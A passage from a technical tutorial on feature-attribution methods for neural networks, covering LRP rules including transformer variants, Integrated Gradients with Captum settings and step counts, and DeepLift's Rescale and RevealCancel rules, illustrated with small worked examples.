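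The gamma rule favours positive weights. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, give it as the same division with each weight w replaced by w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. If the bias keeps its share, the scores for the example network depend on γ as follows:

| γ | x1 | x2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (epsilon rule) | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 2.27 | −0.67 | −0.61 |
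| 1 | 1.60 | −0.33 | −0.27 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1, apart from rounding, so conservation alone isn't enough to choose between them. A larger γ shrinks the large opposing scores, which reduces noise in deep networks but also weakens the evidence against the target. In the limit of large γ, the scores match those of guided backpropagation, and x2 again gets a score of 0.

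Captum's `LRP` class uses the epsilon rule unless the user sets a different one through a layer's `rule` attribute. The alternatives in the source code are the gamma rule, a rule that counts only positive contributions, and an identity rule that passes relevance on unchanged. The defaults cover linear layers, two-dimensional convolutions, batch normalisation and common pooling layers, while ReLU, tanh and dropout pass relevance on unchanged. Captum raises an error if a layer has no rule or if the model uses the same module twice. It has no rules for attention or layer normalisation, so it can't handle a standard transformer. Lee and Millan Arias list Captum among the libraries that make LRP hard to customise.

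### How positive-only rules lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that many altered backward passes give almost the same map whatever the network's last layers compute. One example is the LRP rule that counts only positive contributions. On VGG-16, its maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were practically identical. The gamma rule approaches this rule as γ grows.

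This happens because a positive-only rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix without negative entries, which mixes the inputs and, over many layers, evens them out. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron below it and 40% to the other. Relevance that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.4) after one layer and (0.504, 0.496) after three. Relevance that starts as (0, 1) becomes (0.496, 0.504) after three. After a few more layers the two results are almost identical, so the information about the class, which was in the starting point, is lost.

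Negative shares prevent this. If each neuron passes 150% of its score to the neuron directly below it and −50% to the other, the same two starting points become (4.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 4.5) after three layers. They stay far apart, but the scores become large and have opposite signs.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in real networks by replacing the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors and propagating both backwards. If a method preserves information, the two results should point in different directions. For nearly all the altered backward passes, their cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The exceptions were DeepLift and the epsilon-type rule, which equals input times gradient.

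DeepLift propagates multipliers, which are ratios of finite changes, and tracks positive and negative contributions separately. At a linear layer, however, a negative weight flips a contribution's sign, so the two kinds mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLift also lost information about later layers. Guided backpropagation instead fails because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. Grad-CAM avoids this failure because it uses the true gradient down to its chosen layer.

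A common compromise uses the epsilon rule in the final dense layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this let the last layers change which regions looked bright, but not the details within a region. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the later layers may do little harm when local features are enough to determine the class, as in some brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. But for a photograph of a cat and a dog, an explanation that ignores those layers can't separate the evidence for each animal.

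### Rules for transformers

The rules above don't cover some of the operations in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The central operation in a transformer is attention, which lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw information from the others. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token, collected in the matrices Q, K and V. The attention weights are A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where d is the dimension of a key vector, and the output is AV. Both A and V depend on the input, so it isn't obvious how to divide relevance between them.

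Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified attention and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradients are unreliable in transformers. Layer normalisation rescales a vector by its own spread, so making the whole vector slightly larger barely changes the result. Input times gradient therefore assigns nearly all the relevance to an implied bias. Their method, CP-LRP, treats both the spread and the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance flows through the values and none reaches the queries and keys.

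AttnLRP keeps the first of these simplifications but drops the second. Its rules are:

- **Products.** Each factor gets half the relevance. Input times gradient would give the full product to both factors and so count it twice.
- **Softmax.** With inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the rule is Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ), where R′ is the relevance arriving from above. This is input times gradient for that one layer. Some relevance goes to an implied bias, since softmax outputs 1/N for each of N inputs even when they are all zero.
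- **Normalisation.** Relevance passes through unchanged.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the scores by replacing tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. The area between the two curves of model output measures how well a method separates important tokens from unimportant ones. AttnLRP did better than all the other methods they compared on Llama 2. In vision transformers, most of the gain came from the gamma rule, which raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 with the epsilon rule to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19.

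AttnLRP does not come first in every test. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used sentences in which the form of a verb depends on its subject, and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. AttnLRP did best on Llama 3.2, but the plain gradient matched its score of 0.775 on the base version of BERT. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions through attention in a forward pass, came first with 0.867. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking depends on the model family.

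*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) compared LRP scores with the effect of removing one token at a time. On short film reviews from the SST dataset, CP-LRP scores matched that effect much better than AttnLRP scores did. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two methods were about equal.

| Test | Model | Input times gradient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
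| Area between curves, IMDB reviews | Llama 2 7B | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 | Achtibat and colleagues |
| Area between curves, next word | Llama 2 7B | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 | Achtibat and colleagues |
| Subject in top two | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.365 | 0.690 | 0.884 | Arras and colleagues |
| Subject in top two | GPT-2 small | 0.262 | 0.738 | 0.705 | Arras and colleagues |
| Correlation with removal, SST | BERT base | – | 0.52 | 0.22 | You and colleagues |
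| Correlation with removal, IMDB | BERT base | – | 0.26 | 0.25 | You and colleagues |

A low correlation with removal doesn't prove that AttnLRP is wrong, since removing one token at a time misses cases where either of two tokens would be enough. You et al. also object, without relying on any such benchmark, that the result of AttnLRP's equal split depends on the order in which a network multiplies. For 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, computing (2 · 3) · 4 gives relevance of 6, 6 and 12, while computing 2 · (3 · 4) gives 12, 6 and 6. They built two small attention networks without softmax that computed the same function in different orders, and the networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

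In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) show that earlier rules leave out the relevance of word order, which a transformer receives separately from the words. Their version adds this relevance to each token's score. Most of the gains over AttnLRP were small. On a test where a higher score is better, the score rose from 0.779 to 0.796 for Llama 2 7B on film reviews, and from 0.559 to 0.562 for Llama 3 8B on next-word prediction. For vision transformers, the method did better than AttnLRP when the least relevant patches were removed first, but worse in half the tests that removed the most relevant patches first.

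Other work makes the rules easier to apply. Arras and colleagues changed a few operations so that PyTorch's ordinary backward pass, multiplied by the input, gives the AttnLRP scores. For a product, for example, they halve the gradient. This ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as Achtibat and colleagues' LXT library, which applied the rules explicitly at each layer. Lee and Millan Arias define rules for 47 basic tensor operations rather than whole layers, so a new architecture doesn't need its own code. Their rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures. On VGG, their attributions scored 1.77, slightly better than the 1.69 from a specialised LRP library.

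Researchers have since used AttnLRP's rules for other purposes. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages the size of the scores over many inputs to estimate how strongly a forecasting model depends on each input variable. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes relevance for individual tokens while a model is running to reduce false statements in its answers.

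## Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, whereas input times gradient uses only the gradient at the input. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, but computing them takes tens or hundreds of passes through the network.

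### The formula

For a target F, an input x and a baseline x′, Integrated Gradients defines

score of xi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline at t = 0 to the actual input at t = 1. If the baseline is a black image, the points along the line are the same photograph at increasing brightness. The term ∂F/∂xi is the gradient for feature i at each point. Since t covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of that gradient along the line. The score is therefore the feature's change from baseline to input, multiplied by the average gradient.

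Input times gradient has the same form as Integrated Gradients, but it uses a baseline of zero and the gradient at t = 1 instead of the average gradient along the line. With a baseline of zero, the two methods agree on a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere, and on a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs without biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies every neuron's value by the same number, so no ReLU switches on or off along the line and the gradient stays constant.

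### Why the scores add up

Completeness is the property that the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). To see why Integrated Gradients has it, follow the output along the line and call it φ(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)). Then φ(0) = F(x′) and φ(1) = F(x). As t increases, each feature i moves at the constant rate xi − x′i, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

φ′(t) = Σi (xi − x′i) · ∂F/∂xi (x′ + t(x − x′)).

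By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so ∫₀¹ φ′(t) dt = φ(1) − φ(0) = F(x) − F(x′). The derivative φ′(t) is a sum with one term per feature, and the integral of each term is that feature's score.

The argument requires F to be continuous. Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers meet this condition, because a ReLU can change the output's slope abruptly without making the output jump. A model that rounds a number or applies a hard threshold doesn't meet it. If F is 0 up to x = 1 and 1 beyond it, the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so x gets an attribution of 0 however far it is from its baseline.

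When the output at the baseline is close to zero, the scores add up to approximately the output itself, as in the example network, where g(0, 0) = 0.

### The example network

The line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) consists of the points (3t, t). Here is the network at five of them:

| t | Point | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | g | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
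| 0.4 | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0.6 | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | (1, −1) |
| 0.8 | (2.4, 0.8) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1, −1) |
| 1.0 | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, −1) |

The first hidden neuron switches on at t = 1/3. From there on, h1 − h2 = (3t − 1) − t = 2t − 1, which becomes positive at t = 1/2. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) for the first half of the line and (1, −1) for the second half, and its average is (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying by the distances 3 and 1 gives the scores

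x1: 3 · 0.5 = 1.5 and x2: 1 · (−0.5) = −0.5,

which sum to 1, the change in the output.

Input times gradient gave (3, −1) because it applied the gradient from the second half of the line to the whole line. Removing x2 raised the output by 1, but Integrated Gradients gives x2 only −0.5. The output is zero along the first half of the line, so x2 has no effect there and only the second half contributes to its attribution.

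Integrated Gradients also gives a sensible score for the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 until t = 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so x scores 2 · 0.5 = 1, the full rise in the output. In the version with two features, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1), each feature scores 0.5, although setting either one alone to 0 doesn't change the output.

Integrated Gradients also removes the jump in attribution at a threshold. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, the gradient is 1 only on the last 1% of the line from the baseline to the input, so the score is 0.1, equal to the output. Input times gradient gave 10.1.

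### Straight lines and other paths

Nothing in the proof of completeness depends on the line being straight. Let γ(t) be any smooth path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, and let γi(t) be the value of feature i at time t. The corresponding path method defines

score of xi = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi (γ(t)) · γi′(t) dt,

where γi′(t) is the speed at which feature i is moving. On the straight line this speed is always xi − x′i, which turns the formula back into Integrated Gradients. The scores of every path method sum to F(x) − F(x′), but the split between the features depends on the path.

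If x1 in the example network moves from 0 to 3 before x2 moves from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 2 and then falls to 1, so the scores are (2, −1). If x2 moves first, the output stays at 0 until x1 moves and raises it to 1, so the scores are (1, 0). These paths have a corner, but the formula works on each straight piece. The average of the two results is (1.5, −0.5), the same as for the straight line, though the two can differ in other networks.

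Economists had already used the straight-line rule, called Aumann–Shapley, to divide the cost of a shared project according to each participant's demand. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because, they say, it is the simplest path and the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. Captum's `IntegratedGradients` class always uses it.

### Approximating the integral

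A large network has no usable formula for the integral, so software computes the gradient at a limited number of points and takes a weighted average:

score of xi ≈ (xi − x′i) · Σk wk · ∂F/∂xi (x′ + tk(x − x′)).

The 2017 paper divides the line into m equal steps and uses the right-hand end of each, so tk = k/m and every weight is 1/m. With five steps, these are exactly the five points in the table above. Three of them have the gradient (1, −1), so the average is (0.6, −0.6) instead of (0.5, −0.5), and the scores are (1.8, −0.6). They sum to 1.2, so the convergence delta is 0.2. In Captum:

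```python
ig = IntegratedGradients(g)
scores, delta = ig.attribute(
    tensor([[3., 1.]]), baselines=tensor([[0., 0.]]), target=0,
    n_steps=5, method="riemann_right", return_convergence_delta=True)
```

With 25 steps, 13 points fall in the second half, and the scores of (1.56, −0.52) sum to 1.04. But the error doesn't shrink smoothly as the number of steps grows. Four steps give exactly (1.5, −0.5) because one of them ends at the switch. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) reports a similar effect in image classifiers, where 5 points could give very accurate scores while 4 or 6 gave very poor ones.

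The reference page, Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, lists five rules for choosing the points and weights. The default is Gauss-Legendre quadrature with 50 steps, which spaces the points unevenly, packing them more densely towards both ends of the line. At (3, 1) the default is exact apart from rounding, but only because its points are symmetric and the gradient switches at the midpoint. At the input (5, 2) the switch comes at t = 1/3, the output is 2, and the exact scores are 10/3 and −4/3. With 50 steps, the five rules give:

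| `method` | Where the points lie | Scores at (5, 2) | Convergence delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| `riemann_left` | Start of each step | (3.30, −1.32) | −0.02 |
| `riemann_right` | End of each step | (3.40, −1.36) | 0.04 |
| `riemann_middle` | Middle of each step | (3.30, −1.32) | −0.02 |
| `riemann_trapezoid` | Evenly from 0 to 1, both ends included | (3.25, −1.30) | −0.05 |
| `gausslegendre` | Unevenly, denser near the ends | (3.27, −1.31) | −0.04 |

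Part of the trapezoid rule's error comes from its weights. In tdhook, a library whose integration code is adapted from Captum's, the rule gives each of 50 points from 0 to 1 a weight of 1/50, halved at the two ends. Because the points have only 49 gaps between them, the weights add up to 0.98 instead of 1. Even a linear model, for which any other rule is exact, therefore gets scores that are 2% too small. Weights based on 49 gaps would bring the sum at (5, 2) to 1.99, the closest in the table.

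A usage guide, also titled Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, describes Gauss-Legendre as the rule that converges fastest. This is fair when the gradient changes smoothly. With m points, the rule is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1, so one point is enough for a function like x1 · x2, whose gradient changes linearly along the line. A ReLU makes the gradient jump, and sampling at fixed points doesn't reveal where between two of them the jump occurred. In the guide's run at (5, 2), 100 Gauss-Legendre steps give attributions of 3.3428 and −1.3371, with a convergence delta of 0.0057.

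### What a small convergence delta shows

Captum reports the delta separately for each example and keeps its sign, so a positive value means the scores sum to more than the change in output. The delta is in the same units as the target output, so a value of 0.01 is negligible if the output changed by 10 and serious if it changed by 0.02. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the delta and adding steps if it is too far from zero.

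The convergence delta checks only the sum of the scores, so errors in individual scores can cancel. For example, consider the function ReLU(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x2) at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The first feature affects the output only in the second half of the path from the baseline to the input, and the second feature only in the first half, so the exact score for each is 0.5. A right-hand Riemann sum with five points gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the delta is zero even though each score is off by a fifth.

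Approximate scores for trained networks can also pass the completeness check and still have large errors. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exact scores for three CIFAR-10 image classifiers and compared them with approximate scores that used enough points to pass the check. The mean relative error was about 25% for two of the networks and 45% for the third. *Revealing Pathway Interactions*, which splits a network's output among the routes a signal can take through its layers, found a milder version of the problem.

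*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports that with 8 steps, the total was within 1% of the change in the output. The list of top-ranked routes needed more steps to stabilize. At 64 steps, it overlapped by more than 90% with the 512-step list for the vast majority of images.

Even exact integration doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. The scores (2, −1) and (1, 0) from the two cornered paths also have a delta of zero, and so do exact scores computed from a badly chosen baseline. The delta measures how well the sum approximates the integral, not whether the integral answers the user's question. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives a language model example in which Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline put too much weight on early words and obscured the word that settled the meaning. The paper attributes this to the part of the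 path near the baseline, where the blended inputs are unlike any real text but have large gradients that dominate the average.

Setting `multiply_by_inputs=False` makes the delta meaningless. Captum then returns the average gradients, which measure sensitivity, without multiplying them by the distances. These gradients need not sum to the change in the output, but Captum still computes the delta in the same way. For the example network, the gradients are (0.5, −0.5) and the delta is −1, however accurate the integration.

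### How many steps, and what they cost

Each step takes a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, which they describe as highly nonlinear. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) used 128 steps for AlexNet, an early image classifier, after comparing the scores with those from 300 steps.

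Captum's default of 50 steps is at the low end of this range, and large language models can need far more. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. The convergence delta levelled off at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. It was more erratic for the Qwen model, so the paper used 1,000 steps there. Since the delta checks only the total, a careful user would also double the number of steps and check whether the individual scores change.

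Kokhlikyan and colleagues timed Captum's Integrated Gradients on VGG19 with a single image and 2,990 steps. The computation took 41.62 seconds on one GPU, 26.41 on four and 15.06 on eight, so eight GPUs were less than three times as fast as one. One GPU took about 14 milliseconds per step, so 50 steps would take roughly 0.7 seconds if time scales in proportion to the number of steps.

Memory is often the tighter limit. Captum builds all the blends at once and runs them as one batch, so 16 images with 50 steps become a batch of 800. The `internal_batch_size` argument splits this batch into chunks that run one after another, so a value of 160 would give five chunks. The chunks can't be smaller than the number of examples. Captum's *FAQ* recommends the largest size that fits in memory, because smaller chunks take longer.

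### Cheaper integration

In a ReLU network, the gradient along the line is constant between the points where neurons switch on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur use this to compute the integral exactly. Their algorithm works layer by layer, solving for the values of t at which a neuron's input crosses zero and cutting the line there. Taking one gradient per piece and weighting it by the piece's length then gives the exact scores. The example network has cuts at 1/3 and 1/2, so it needs only three gradients.

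Real networks have many more pieces. The three CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 per image, so the exact method is more useful for calibrating the approximate one than for replacing it. Among images that needed no more than 1,000 points, the left-hand rule took an average of 137, 150 and 269 points to come within 5% of the exact scores, while the trapezoid rule took 92, 92 and 223. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore recommend the trapezoid rule, though it did worse on some images. Captum's version uses smaller weights, so it may not show the same advantage.

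Another approach is to put the points where the output changes. In an example from *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023), the image classifier InceptionV3 recognises an image with a probability of 0.83 a quarter of the way from black, and 0.89 at the full image. Most of the points on the remaining three quarters add little. The paper's method divides the line into a few equal intervals, measures the change in probability over each, and allots steps in proportion to the square root of that change. If the changes over four intervals are 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, then 80 steps are split into 40, 20, 10 and 10. Allotting them in direct proportion would leave only about four for each of the last two intervals.

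Allocating steps by the change in probability across each interval reached the same convergence delta 2.6 to 3.6 times as fast as spacing them evenly, with the larger gain at the stricter tolerance. Measuring the probabilities took between 0.2% and 3.2% of the running time. But the comparison relies on the delta, so it doesn't establish that the individual scores were equally accurate. An interval in which the probability rises and falls back would also get few steps, because the net change is small.

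The number of steps can also vary between baselines. *XU-RS* (2026) used 128 baselines to explain a language model's uncertainty, with 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. That comes to 73,216 gradients, 28% of the number needed to use 2,048 steps for every baseline. This count excludes the earlier runs and checks, so the actual saving was smaller.

A more radical option is to design the network so that the integral is easy to compute. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* removes the biases, which makes the gradient constant along the line from zero to the input, so one forward and one backward pass are enough. This works only with a baseline of zero. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows any baseline. Its networks, which process graphs such as molecules,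 replace the ReLU with z + θz², where θ is a learned constant. Each layer at most doubles the degree of the network's polynomial. With three layers, the output has degree at most 8 and its gradient at most 7, so four Gauss-Legendre points integrate the gradient exactly. The number of points doubles with every further layer, and repeated squaring can make the values inside a deep network very large. Neither design helps explain a model that has already been trained.

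Researchers often want scores for the internal components of large language models, such as attention heads. The amount of computation then depends on whether they move the components along the line one at a time or together. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares several ways of estimating what happens when a head's activation changes from its value on one prompt to its value on another. Moving one head at a time with 10 steps takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving all the heads together takes only 10, but it measures something different, because each head's gradient then depends on how far the others have moved. The paper's own method replaces integration with a second-order correction to the gradient at the starting point. This correction captures how the gradient begins to change, and the method needs two backward passes for all the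 heads at once.

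## DeepLift

DeepLift compares an input with a baseline, as Integrated Gradients does, but needs only a single backward pass. It replaces the derivative of each activation function with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input, so it doesn't have to sample gradients along the line from the baseline to the input. Shrikumar and colleagues write the name as DeepLIFT, short for Deep Learning Important FeaTures. Their 2017 paper describes two rules for activation functions, Rescale and RevealCancel, and Captum offers only Rescale.

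### Reference activations and multipliers

DeepLift papers call the baseline the reference. A forward pass on the reference gives each neuron's reference activation, t⁰, and a forward pass on the actual input gives its activation, t. The neuron's difference from reference is Δt = t − t⁰.

Suppose the neurons x1, …, xn together determine t. DeepLift gives each of them a contribution Ci, and the contributions must satisfy

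C1 + … + Cn = Δt.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It is the same as completeness, except that it holds at every neuron as well as at the output.

A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that produced it:

m(xi → t) = Ci / Δxi.

If a neuron is 4 above its reference and accounts for 2 of the rise in t, its multiplier is 0.5. A partial derivative is the same kind of ratio for an infinitely small change, and multipliers combine in the same way as derivatives. With a hidden layer y1, y2, … between the features and a target z,

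m(xi → z) = Σj m(xi → yj) · m(yj → z).

Multiplying both sides of this chain rule by Δxi and summing over the features shows that it preserves the total. For each hidden neuron yj, the terms Δxi · m(xi → yj) add up to Δyj, which leaves Σj Δyj · m(yj → z). This is the sum of the hidden layer's contributions to z, so it equals Δz. So if each step of the network satisfies summation-to-delta, the scores of the input features do too, and one backward pass can compute them.

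### The Linear and Rescale rules

The chain rule needs a multiplier for every step. For a weighted sum y = b + Σ wi·xi, the bias is the same for the input and the reference, so it cancels, leaving Δy = Σ wi·Δxi. The Linear rule gives xi the contribution wi·Δxi, so the multiplier is the weight wi. Biases never receive a score, unlike under the epsilon rule of layer-wise relevance propagation.

An activation function y = f(z) has only one input, so that input must account for all of Δy. The Rescale rule therefore sets the multiplier to

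Δy / Δz = (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰).

When z is very close to z⁰, this divides one tiny number by another. The ratio approaches the derivative at z⁰, so an implementation can use the derivative instead.

DeepLift avoids both problems that affect input times gradient. In the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 1/2, and each feature scores 0.5, although both gradients are zero. For the threshold function ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, the multiplier is 0.1/10.1 and the score is 0.1, equal to the output. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores in both cases.

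The two methods disagree on the example network:

| Step | At (3, 1) | At (0, 0) | Difference | Multiplier of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 − 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| h1 = ReLU(x1 − 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| h2 = ReLU(x2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 − h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 for h1, −1 for h2 |
| g = ReLU(h1 − h2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying along each route gives x1 a multiplier of 1 · 2/3 · 1 · 1 = 2/3 and x2 a multiplier of 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1. The scores are then

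x1: 3 · 2/3 = 2 and x2: 1 · (−1) = −1,

which sum to 1. Input times gradient gave (3, −1) and Integrated Gradients (1.5, −0.5). The ratio 2/3 leaves out the unit of x1 that only brought the first neuron to its threshold.

### DeepLift as a modified gradient

Ancona and colleagues showed that the Rescale rule amounts to an ordinary backward pass with one substitution. Wherever the chain rule calls for the derivative of an activation function, DeepLift uses a different number, and at the end it multiplies the result by the feature's difference from the baseline. The epsilon rule fits the same scheme if ε is negligible:

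| Method | Replaces f′(z) with | First hidden ReLU of the example network | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | f′(z), unchanged | 1 | xi |
| Epsilon rule | f(z) / z | 2/2 = 1 | xi |
| DeepLift, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | 2/3 | xi − xi⁰ |

If a network has no biases and its activation functions give 0 at 0, a baseline of zeros makes every reference activation zero. The last two rows are then identical.

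The Rescale ratio is also the average of the derivative f′ between z⁰ and z. Integrated Gradients multiplies the derivatives along a route through the network at each point on the line from the baseline to the input, then averages the products. DeepLift first averages the derivative at each neuron, then multiplies the averages. The two methods give the same scores when the network has only one layer of activation functions.

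In the example network, the input to the last ReLU starts at 0, dips to −1/3 and then climbs to 1 as the features move along the line from the baseline. The ReLU is off for the first half of the line, so that half adds nothing to the Integrated Gradients scores. The Rescale rule uses only the end points, 0 and 1, so its multiplier is 1 and the dip has no effect.

This reduces the computation DeepLift needs, but also makes its scores depend on intermediate values inside the network. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different scores, which is Sundararajan and colleagues' main objection to the method.

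### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule can give all the credit to one of two features that are both necessary. The smaller of two numbers, min(i1, i2), is a simple case. A network can compute it as

min(i1, i2) = i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2).

At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. Through the ReLU, i1 contributes −3, which cancels its direct contribution of 3, and the scores are (0, 1). Integrated Gradients gives the same scores, because i2 is smaller than i1 all along the line from the baseline to the input, so the gradient there is (0, 1). Both methods give i1 a score of 0, even though setting either feature to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

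Shrikumar and colleagues trace the problem to positive and negative contributions that cancel inside the ReLU. Their remedy, the RevealCancel rule, splits the change in a neuron's input into a positive part Δz⁺ and a negative part Δz⁻, and measures the effect of each part both with and without the other:

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

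The Linear rule produces the two parts by sorting the terms wi·Δxi by sign. The parts add up to Δy, and their multipliers are Δy⁺/Δz⁺ and Δy⁻/Δz⁻.

In the min network, Δz⁺ = 3 comes from i1 and Δz⁻ = −1 comes from i2. Adding the positive part first raises the ReLU's output by 3, and adding it second raises the output by 2, so Δy⁺ = 2.5. Adding the negative part first changes nothing, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so Δy⁻ = −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i1, which gives

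i1: 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and i2: 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

The average over both orders is a Shapley value, an idea from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can switch from their baseline to their actual values. The number of orders is very large when there are many features, so RevealCancel groups the terms at a neuron into two players, one for all the positive terms and one for all the negative terms.

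Here is how that works out in three small networks at (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros:

| Network | Rescale | RevealCancel | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the third network, neither feature can raise the output alone, so their Shapley values are equal. But both features increase the sum, so RevealCancel puts them in the same group and divides the group's effect in proportion to their sizes. RevealCancel therefore only approximates the Shapley values, though it happens to match them exactly in the first two networks.

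RevealCancel can also give nonzero scores at a neuron whose output didn't change. Suppose a ReLU's input starts at −2, receives +3 and −2, and ends at −1. Its output is 0 before and after, so the Rescale rule passes nothing back. Under RevealCancel, the positive part would have switched the neuron on if it had come first, so the two parts get 0.5 and −0.5. The Rescale rule's zeros are preferable when changes below the threshold are noise.

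### Tests on digits and DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues compared the rules on two tasks in their 2017 paper. For the first, they trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits, reaching 99.2% test accuracy, and used the scores to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they scored every pixel for both classes and subtracted its score for 3 from its score for 8. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). They measured success by how far this shifted the log-odds (the difference between the two logits) from the old class towards the new one.

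Across 1,000 images of the original class, DeepLift with RevealCancel shifted the log-odds more than the other backpropagation-based methods. Replacing RevealCancel with the Rescale rule in various layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients did about equally well with 5 and 10 steps, so a coarse approximation of the integral probably doesn't explain its lower result. Guided backpropagation distinguished the classes poorly, which is consistent with the fact that it discards negative signals. The task suits DeepLift well because erased pixels take the colour of the background, which was also the baseline.

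The second task used the simulated DNA sequences on which input times gradient scores jumped at a threshold. The random letters were A or T with probability 0.3 each and C or G with probability 0.2 each. The inserted patterns bind two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, and a sequence could contain up to three copies of each pattern. A quarter of the sequences contained both patterns, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. A network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer learned to predict whether a sequence contained the GATA1 pattern, whether it contained the TAL1 pattern, and whether it contained both.

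The known patterns showed what good scores should look like. TAL1 patterns should score high for the TAL1 question and low for the GATA1 question, and stronger matches should score higher. For the "both" question, each pattern should score higher in a sequence that also contains the other.

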